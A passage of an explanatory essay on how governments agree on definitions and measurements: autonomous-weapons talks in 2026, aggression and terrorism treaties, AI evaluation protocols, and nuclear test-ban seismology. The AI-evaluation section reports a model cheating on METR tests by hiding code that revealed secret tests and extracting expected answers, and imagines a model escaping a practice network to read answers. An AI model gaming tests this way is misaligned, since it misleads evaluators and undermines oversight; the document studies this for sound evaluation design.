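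Some provisions that might have gone further were cut before the end. On 3 September 2026, In den Bosch removed a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with the law. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. He suggested that later negotiations could revisit the matter.

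The July draft had already dropped a restriction on targets, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected to the omission. The ICRC wanted to limit autonomous attacks to things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but an autonomous weapon might strike it in the afternoon, when it is carrying civilians again. The ICRC also proposed banning LAWS that are triggered by a person's presence, because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would reliably spare the wounded and those trying to surrender.

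Delegates from several countries said the text's modest status made it easier to accept. Portugal's delegate told the group, "we are not negotiating a treaty", and said this gave "added room for flexibility". Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Austria called the common understanding "no minor feat", but said that a few delegations had demanded changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Governments with opposite aims were able to agree on which weapons they were discussing because the text placed almost no new limits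 on those weapons.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts had left the next step to the convention's Review Conference, held every five years, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Campaigners wanted the conference to give the group one year to negotiate a protocol banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted that more than 70 states had supported the rolling text as a basis for negotiations.

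At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia had welcomed the experts' report and hoped the conference would endorse it, but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It thought each state should choose its own forms of human control, and it wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussions. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The experts will also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Governments had agreed on one term in September,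 but Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

Supporters point out that the group now has to produce an instrument, whereas its old mandate was to formulate elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Critics compare the new mandate with what most states had asked for and with UN Secretary-General António Guterres's deadline of the end of 2026 for a binding agreement. In den Bosch had conceded in March that the talks would realistically miss that date, according to ThePrint. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

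The two camps agree on what the mandate permits but disagree about what opponents of binding rules will do in 2028. The critics have the stronger case. The convention works by consensus, so a government that blocked the word "negotiate" this year can block a binding protocol then, and nothing in the mandate increases the consequences of refusing.

Supporters gain a draft that they could take to another forum. Governments disappointed by earlier talks under the same convention negotiated separate treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Russia may have had this in mind when it told the September meeting that discussing LAWS in other forums would be counterproductive. A treaty without the main producers would have less effect on the battlefield, though it could still make the weapons harder to sell and harder to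 defend in public.

### Aggression, a definition that waited for a use

Governments have also dealt with a contested definition by combining a general formula with a list of examples. In December 1974, after more than twenty years of intermittent committee work, the UN General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression without a vote. The formula was the use of armed force by one state against another's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, and the examples included invasion, bombardment and blockade.

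The definition was guidance for the Security Council, which could decide that a listed act was not aggression in the circumstances, or that an unlisted act was. The five permanent members kept their veto over any such finding. Like paragraph 25, the text was broad and committed its most powerful supporters to very little.

The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, named aggression as a crime but barred the Court from trying anyone for it until the parties had defined it. In Kampala in 2010, the parties reused the list of acts from the 1974 definition and added two limits. The crime applies only to people who control or direct a state's political or military action, and only to acts whose character, gravity and scale make them a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter.

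The 1974 list had already settled whether a blockade counts as aggression, and the drafters in Kampala argued instead about whom the Court could try. Its jurisdiction over aggression began only in July 2018. It does not cover nationals of states outside the statute, including the United States, Russia and China, unless the Security Council refers the case. Invasion is the first act on the 1974 list, but the Court cannot try Russian leaders for aggression over the invasion of Ukraine, because Russia can veto a referral.

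### Terrorism, treaties without the word

Governments have left the general definition of terrorism open for decades because they could not agree on whether it should cover people who fight a foreign occupation, or the conduct of a state's own armed forces. So they wrote treaties about particular acts. Under the 1970 convention on hijacking, anyone who unlawfully seizes an aircraft in flight by force or threats commits an offence, and a state that finds the hijacker must extradite him or submit the case to its prosecutors, without having to decide whether he is a terrorist.

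Treaties on hostage-taking, bombings and the financing of terrorism followed in 1979, 1997 and 1999. The financing treaty contains something close to a general definition of terrorism, though only for its own purposes. Negotiations on a comprehensive convention began in 2000 but have not produced one. The General Assembly's legal committee was again debating "Measures to eliminate international terrorism" in October 2025, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee, 4th plenary meeting* (2025).

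This method produced duties that courts could apply, which the 1974 definition of aggression did not do for decades. But a new kind of attack may fall outside the existing treaties until someone writes another, and governments remain free to call their opponents terrorists under domestic law.

The weapons talks could follow the same method. A short protocol might ban weapons that fire on anyone who comes near, without defining autonomy, much as the 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers but not other lasers. But most governments wanted hijackers punished, whoever they were, whereas several of those in Geneva want to keep their options open on autonomous weapons. A narrower text would not remove Russia's objection to new restrictions, although opponents would have to defend a particular weapon instead of complaining that the category is vague.

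### What the characterisation achieved

The clearest gain is that China's narrow 2018 definition did not prevail. A text that China accepted now counts a hunting drone as a LAWS even if its crew can recall it, so a government can no longer easily claim that the talks concern only weapons that do not exist. Delegates can now debate human control with the same weapons in mind. A defence ministry could also use paragraph 25 at home, as the United States uses its directive, to decide which systems need additional testing before use.

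The wider dispute has barely changed. Governments still disagree about whether to ban any weapon that is lawful today, how closely a person must supervise an attack, and whether the rules should be legally binding. They may revise or abandon the definition if they try to settle those questions. The December 2025 version left open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and Türkiye pointed out in September that the final paragraph is still without prejudice to future understandings.

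If a real prohibition enters the draft before 2028, governments that want to keep certain weapons will probably ask for exclusions, starting with air defence. Treaty supporters would do well to prepare a short list of exclusions they could accept, and to offer them only in exchange for a rule that restricts the weapons still covered.

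## Agreeing how an AI model is to be tested

Governments that agree on what an AI "intrusion" is still need a common evaluation protocol to measure how often a model succeeds at one. By contrast, the diplomats who argued for years in Geneva about which weapons count as autonomous never had to measure one.

### What the protocol has to fix

The table shows what Governments A and B might write down for their hypothetical cyber test, in which a model tries to fetch a hidden file from each of 40 practice networks.

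| Choice | What A and B might agree |
|---|---|
| Model version and access | The exact version and the company that hosts it, with the filter against hacking requests switched off. Testers may read the model's reasoning. |
| Tasks | Version 1.0 of the 40 networks, all unpublished |
| Prompts | One common set of instructions, which each team may improve using separate practice tasks |
| Tools | A command line and the Python programming language, without internet access |
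| Effort and budget | The highest reasoning setting and up to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt |
| Number of trials | Ten attempts at each network |
| Scoring | The average share of attempts that fetch the file. The teams also report the share of networks broken at least once. |
| Cheating | Counts as failure, but the teams also report the score with cheating counted as success |
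| Uncertainty and reporting | A 95 per cent confidence interval, a list of all settings, and full logs kept for two years |

Even a choice as minor as the chat format can change a test result. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that a model trained to expect one chat format may fail dramatically when testers use another. A government that wanted a low score for its own company's model could insist on a format the model wasn't trained to expect, without changing any of the tasks.

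### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. To estimate it, METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to the successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

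GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests, for example, and in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

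| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If a government had imposed a duty that applied at a time horizon of 40 hours, it could not have told from this test whether the duty applied, and it would also have needed the developer's data.

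Each rule has a defect. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the work without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts, which looks neutral, left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

If a model in a cyber test breaks out of the practice network and reads the answers on the testers' own server, it has failed the task but shown more skill at intrusion than the task required. A and B should therefore describe such attempts separately, whatever rule they choose for the official score. They also need to give the model the same instructions, because METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats.

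The parties must also settle who controls publication of the test results. A government is unlikely to accept a test of a rival country's model if the company that made the model can block publication. For example, OpenAI gave METR access to a model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, but under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve METR's post. METR reported that this review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

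### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. That September, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines, among other things, what the model can remember from one move to the next.

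With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that testers can't read, and condenses long conversations. The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap is even wider at the same setting. At "high", Astra scored 54.8 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. It scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even when reasoning was set to "none".

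OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July, when it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about similar features and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison, which TNW had also printed. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still far above Sol's 7.8.

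ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares companies' models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A threshold meant to identify dangerous models should normally be based on tests that use the developer's features, since customers will have them. But then the testers depend on features designed by the company under test, and they can't see part of the model's reasoning. A government might accept those limits when testing an ally's models but not a rival's.

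### The evaluation network's three joint tests

The evaluation network began with exercises meant to find such differences. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. They described the results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

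One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes first showed the model eight worked examples, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Singapore still measured 89.9 per cent, the United Kingdom 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how the software extracted the answer from the model's text and how much text the model could write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

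On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the American score was 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. The gap came from how hard each team had tried to raise the score, not from a bug that engineers could fix by comparing logs. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving the prompts, while the other two teams had given it basic instructions.

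Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first reported it in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, and Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes tested the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The roughly 700 English prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups.

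Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 per cent. These figures are rough because most come from a single run. A third model graded the answers and people in each country checked the grades, but these people sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which would be impolite, so a rule that counts only explicit refusals could make a model look less safe in those languages than it is.

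The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages. Two models graded the agents' behaviour. *International joint testing exercise*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary, reports that they disagreed with human graders in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and that the models were mostly more lenient. Two governments that ran the same test but used different models as graders could disagree about whether a model is safe.

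The British institute led the work on cyber attacks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British, Australian and EU teams gave two open models 40 hard hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The teams allowed ten attempts at each task and then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Both models worked around the loss of a tool, for instance by running Python from the command line, and raising the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. The models solved about a tenth or fewer of the Cybench tasks and well over half of the Intercode ones.

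These models were too weak for a bigger budget to help much on Cybench, so this does not necessarily contradict the 2024 pilot, in which small differences in method had large effects. UK AISI cautioned that more capable models might respond differently, and the METR and ARC Prize results a year later support that.

The scoring rule could still have changed the result greatly. One model, Model F, succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks. All 45 count as solved if one success in ten attempts is enough, but none do if the model has to succeed every time, so its score on the same runs would differ by 57 percentage points.

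The full report on the exercise and the British summary also contradict each other on one result. In the full report, Model E did worse when testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and Model F hardly changed. The British summary reverses the two models. The network kept the models' names secret, so outsiders cannot test them to see which version is right.

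### From eight areas of consensus to a guidance document

In February 2026, the network published the points its members could agree on, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. There were eight:

1. Evaluators should state what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
2. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. They should test a model's best performance or its everyday performance, depending on the objective.
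4. They should check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. They should report each evaluation separately.
6. They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
7. They should report uncertainty and test under realistic conditions.
8. They should consider different languages and cultures.

Few testers would object to any of these eight points. A and B could accept them all and still fill in the whole protocol differently, because the points contain no numbers or settings.

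The members left five questions open. They had not settled whether to build evaluations on "risk models" (theories of how a capability could lead to harm) or what evaluators should do first when money and staff are short. They also had not agreed on what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a complete AI system instead of the model inside it.

The network's first guidance document followed in July, when its members met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says it is meant to help third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark evaluations that the American standards institute had released for public comment early in the year. In February, NIST had noted that the network's consensus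 reflected much of NIST's own work. The OECD's rules on chemical laboratories had also started from an American text.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is more specific than the February list. On comparability, it separates how a model produces answers from how testers score them. The scoring criteria and graders should always be the same for every model. The prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. By this standard, the Americans' extra work on SQuAD2.0 was legitimate only if the institutes wanted to know the model's best performance.

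Evaluators who adjust prompts until the score goes up can fit the prompts to the particular questions. The guidance therefore tells them to divide the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, typically 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. It also tells them not to look at the final set while tuning.

This is sound advice, but costly for a small test. A and B would have only 8 to 12 of their 40 networks left for the final score. If the model breaks into a share *p* of *n* networks, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is roughly

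1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at 40 per cent, the margin is about 15 percentage points for 40 networks and 34 points for 8, so with only 8 the governments could not tell whether the model was below a threshold of 50 per cent. The formula assumes one attempt at each network. Repeated attempts help somewhat but don't make up for having few networks. For a margin of 10 points, the governments need about 92 networks in the final set. They could use the original 40 for tuning and build the final set from scratch, since the network's percentages are only a rule of thumb and a large set needs a smaller share for tuning.

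Under the rules on records, evaluators should keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and any grading model's assessments. They should also record the model version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. Tests are numbered so that a significant redesign changes version 1.0.0 to 2.0.0, while a bug fix changes it to 1.0.1. If the two governments announce different scores, their engineers can use these records to look for the cause, as the three institutes did with GSM8K.

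The guidance covers how to prevent and detect cheating. Evaluators should cut off internet access unless the test needs it, isolate the test environment and search the transcripts for suspicious behaviour. The guidance does not specify whether a cheating attempt counts as a failure, counts as a success or is not counted, so two institutes could both follow it and one could report 11 hours and the other 270 hours for the same model.

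Even the meaning of "evaluation" is only partly agreed. The network uses the word for a set of tasks given to a model, but notes in a footnote that others often call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. The NIST draft uses "performance optimisation" for what the network calls "capability elicitation", although the United States belongs to the network. These differences are harmless as long as each document defines its own terms, but anyone translating the documents into Chinese would need to know about them.

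### Did the network agree only where little was at stake?

The guidance covers existing automated tests, such as multiple-choice questions and open questions that a model grades. It leaves out tests of agents and of safeguards, propensity tests (which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), and human uplift studies (which measure whether AI improves people's performance on a task more than, say, an internet search would). The Australian government's summary, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), notes that building new evaluations and interpreting the results are also outside its scope.

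These gaps include most of what a security official would want to know. The invented cyber test and METR's software tasks are both agent tests, and a test of whether a model helps an amateur make a weapon would be an uplift study. The members may therefore have agreed only where national security was not involved. The choice of school mathematics for the first joint test and the absence of the United States from the named participants in both 2025 exercises fit that view.

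The network's members, however, tested jailbreaks, fraud and hacking together before they wrote any guidance, and the cyber team used a version of Cybench built by the American institute. The technical explanation for the gaps is also plausible. Agent tests depend on extra software, tools and isolated environments, which often go wrong. In the 2025 exercise, the two models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The members plan to work on agents next, which they would be unlikely to do if the subject were off limits.

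The better explanation is that the members avoided sensitive material more than sensitive subjects. The hacking tasks were public and the two models that attempted them were open, so no government had to reveal a secret test or a weakness in a model only it had seen. The members' decision not to address how to interpret the results is harder to explain by technical difficulty alone. Agreeing on what a score means comes close to agreeing on a threshold, and governments have reasons to avoid that however good the science becomes.

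These governments are also on fairly good terms with one another, so their agreement on methods is weak evidence that the United States and China could agree on the same things. The coming work on agents will be a better test of the network itself, especially if it includes a hacking test that isn't already public.

### Comparing methods without handing over the tasks

A realistic hacking test may reveal which weaknesses a government knows about, and a good biology test may contain instructions for making a weapon. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper by Canada's AI Safety Institute, recommends openness by default, except for dangerous content, methods of defeating safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data. Evaluators who withhold questions can still explain how they wrote and checked them, describe their general features, and publish some invented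 examples.

The Canadians distinguish three audiences. The public should get enough detail to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments and members of the network may see more, and developers may need the full details to fix their models. A rival government fits none of these groups well, because it needs more detail than the public does to believe a result, but it is one of the parties the tasks are being kept from.

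A and B could deal with this in two stages. First, both run a public benchmark on the same open model and exchange everything, including the logs. This is how the three institutes found their errors on GSM8K, and it exposes no secrets. Once their public scores match, each runs its private tasks on that open model and gives the other only the score, the margin of error and a description of the tasks.

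If A's private test gives 30 per cent and B's gives 55, A and B have reason to think that B's private tasks are easier, because their methods produced the same result on the public tasks. They could adjust their thresholds accordingly. This inference could be wrong, for instance if B's engineers tried harder on the private tasks than on the public ones.

Each government should also send the other a digital fingerprint of its task files before testing begins. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the tasks, but it changes if anyone alters the files, so neither side can replace a hard task unnoticed after seeing the scores. It can't show whether the tasks are good. To check that, the governments would have to let an inspector or a neutral laboratory examine a sample, and some will refuse. The two-stage comparison would still achieve more than a simple exchange of best practices between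 Washington and Beijing.

Secrecy also keeps the test useful for longer. If developers train a model on published questions, its score no longer predicts how it will do on new ones. If evaluators publish only part of the test, a much higher score on that part suggests that the model has seen the answers. The Canadians think a large proportion has to stay private for this to work, though evaluators still disagree about how much.

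### Why a test needs an expiry date

Hiding the questions does not stop models from improving. El Filali and Bedar note that benchmarks used to last for years and now last for months. They cite advice from Ofir Press, who created a well-known coding benchmark, that the best models should score no more than 10 per cent on a new test at release. ARC-AGI-3 would have met that standard as late as the summer of 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent.

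By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that the new model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to tell strong models apart. The claim is fair for the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra's scores at the six reasoning settings ran from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent. The test could barely distinguish the model reasoning at length from the same model not reasoning at all. With the Standard harness, the scores ran from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, which left room for stronger models to score higher. If two governments had adopted the benchmark in the spring, its ability to distinguish strong models by the autumn would have depended on one line about memory in the protocol.

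Test settings go out of date too. A limit of 2.5 million tokens was ample for the models in the 2025 exercise, but a stronger model might still be making progress when the tokens ran out, and its score would be too low. The parties should therefore review the whole protocol, just as regulators had to replace Europe's old car test along with its gentle driving cycle.

Even with a one-year limit, A and B should be able to end their test early if a model scores above 80 per cent, if the tasks leak, or if engineers find faults in more than a few of them. Before they retire the old test, they should run it and its replacement on the same few models. If a model scores 70 per cent on the old tasks and 35 on the new, the threshold has to change as well.

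The parties also have to decide what happens if the new test isn't ready in time. If the threshold lapses with the old test, a government that dislikes the duty attached to the threshold can escape that duty by delaying the replacement. It would be safer to keep the old test in force until the parties adopt a new one, and to treat any model that saturates the old test as above the threshold. The government whose company has the strongest model would then have a reason to help write harder tasks.

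## How arms control negotiators agreed on measurements

Nuclear negotiators had to agree on measurement methods long before AI negotiators did. To ban or limit underground nuclear explosions, they needed a way to detect an explosion and measure its size from far away. Scientists from rival states worked on this from 1958 until the 1990s, with very uneven results.

### The Conference of Experts in 1958

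In 1958 the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear tests first and arrange the controls later, while the United States wanted the controls first. President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts, and called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the two governments read this phrase differently. Soviet officials thought a treaty would follow and the experts would only settle the details, but the Americans thought the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

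Experts from eight countries met in Geneva on 1 July. By the end of the month they had drafted conclusions on detecting explosions by sound waves, earth tremors, radioactive debris and electromagnetic signals, as the British prime minister told Parliament (Hansard (1958)). Underground tests were the hard part because a deep explosion, like an earthquake, sends out only seismic waves. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, the American Rainier explosion of 1957, which yielded 1.7 kilotons (one kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT).

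Negotiators had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, the ground first moves down at some stations. Observers need many stations to see that first movement clearly for a small explosion, so the size of the network depended on how small an explosion the governments wanted to detect.

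The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that about 650 stations could identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts, which he believed could identify the same share of events of 5 kilotons or more. On 21 August, after seven weeks, both sides agreed to recommend a system based on his proposal.

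The experts left open what to do about events that the system could not identify. The Western delegations wanted an inspection for each one. The Soviet delegation wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The experts had chosen 5 kilotons as a compromise between two networks, although only politicians could say how large a secret test their countries could tolerate.

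### How new data reopened the finding

The United States set off more underground explosions that October, in a series called Hardtack II. In January 1959 its chief negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that Penney's system would reach 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons. James Fisk, who had led the American experts, considered the new data much more reliable than those from Rainier (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*). An American panel on improving the network still warned that the sample of explosions was small (Office of the Historian's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*).

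Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data, then agreed to a second technical meeting in November and December. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* uses the verbatim records to show that every scientist there sided with his own government. Yevgeny Fedorov, the chief Soviet expert, treated the 1958 report as binding, while the Americans treated it as an estimate that new data could correct. The Soviet experts objected that the American seismograph did not meet the report's specification, and Fisk replied that no existing instrument did.

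They also disagreed about which readings to use. Seismic waves arrive weakly at stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, because a layer deep in the Earth bends them elsewhere. The Soviet experts left out stations in this "shadow zone", and the Americans kept them. For the same explosion, Blanca, the Americans calculated an average magnitude of 4.8 and the Soviet experts 5.1. (Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the seismic signal, so one whole unit means a signal ten times as strong.) The two delegations then fitted different formulas to the tests, with *M* for magnitude and *Y* for yield in kilotons:

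- United States: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet Union: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a one-kiloton explosion the logarithm is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. The difference mattered because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The Americans concluded that observers would have to distinguish a one-kiloton test from 25,000 earthquakes a year, while the Soviet experts put the number at 3,000 in their final report. A formula for Nevada published in 1981 gives 3.92, almost exactly halfway between those two magnitudes.

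Barth found no evidence that the scientists argued in bad faith, and one episode supports him. The Americans presented a theory that a large underground cavity could weaken an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviet side asked why a country that wanted a treaty would pay people to work out how to evade it. But Hans Bethe, one of the two physicists who defended the theory, was a prominent supporter of a test ban.

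The meeting ended with a report that had one annex of agreed recommendations and three that gave separate national views. In 1963 the governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but continued testing underground.

The Americans were right to bring in the new data, since a finding based on one small explosion was bound to need correction. But the experts had agreed on no procedure for correcting it, so each revision looked like an attempt to back out. The pessimism about detection also proved excessive. According to Richards and Zavales, an American seismologist told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, but the true number was about zero. They estimate that the 1958 network, which nobody built, would have been about ten times as sensitive as the United States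 said it needed in 1963.

In early 1960, the United States proposed banning all underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted the figure but also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. American experts thought 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kilotons. It later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at what became the main Soviet site. The two governments had unknowingly almost agreed on a limit four times as strict for the Soviet Union as for the United States.

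### Twenty years of seismic trials

After a meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional conferences of experts would achieve nothing. In 1976, Sweden proposed a permanent group of seismologists to make at least partial progress while a full test ban was out of reach, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019). Console, the group's Italian member, tells its history in *The GSE Story* (2025).

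The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts that July and asked it to specify a network of seismic stations, the links between them, and centres to process the data. The group did not have to decide how good the network had to be for a treaty, the question that had caused so much trouble after 1958.

The seismologists divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short report on each signal, with its arrival time, strength and frequency, which a station could send by telex. Level II was the full recording, which a station supplied on request. They then tested the arrangement around the world:

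- In 1984, stations exchanged mainly Level I data over the World Meteorological Organization's communication links.
- In 1991, they added full recordings, sent over faster links. Experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, processed the results.
- From January 1995, they tried out a prototype of a single international data centre.

The group reported to the Conference on Disarmament that most of the procedures in the 1984 trial worked but some needed more development. Even then, the delegations disagreed about whether future work should take account of the test-ban question on the conference's agenda. They could continue without settling this because the trials mostly recorded natural earthquakes, and a wrong reading would not lead to accusations against anyone.

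The third trial ran while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The trial's plan had 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, and the 1996 treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. Ringdal (1996), who had been the group's scientific secretary, wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the treaty's four detection technologies, largely because of the group. He was not a neutral judge, but the similarity between the two networks supports his claim. The treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring stations operate.

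Governments can also use a technical group to appear to be making progress. This group met for almost two decades before serious treaty negotiations began, and the nuclear powers set off hundreds of explosions during that time.

### One explosion, two yields

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. This limit had little to do with what seismologists could measure. An American agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). The United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, though both countries said they were observing it.

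American analysts estimated the size of a Soviet test by averaging the magnitudes that stations around the world had measured, then converting the average into kilotons with a formula based on explosions of known yield. Most of those explosions had taken place in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lets more of it through.

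Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, where *m*b is the magnitude of the fastest seismic waves:

- Semipalatinsk: *m*b = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*
- Nevada: *m*b = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Take a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is

4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08

An analyst who converts this with the Nevada formula gets

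log *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or about 465 kilotons.

A legal test would appear to be three times the limit. By the same arithmetic, any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would look like a violation. The exact figure depends on the formula. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives a different formula for Nevada, which converts the legal test's signal to about 370 kilotons.

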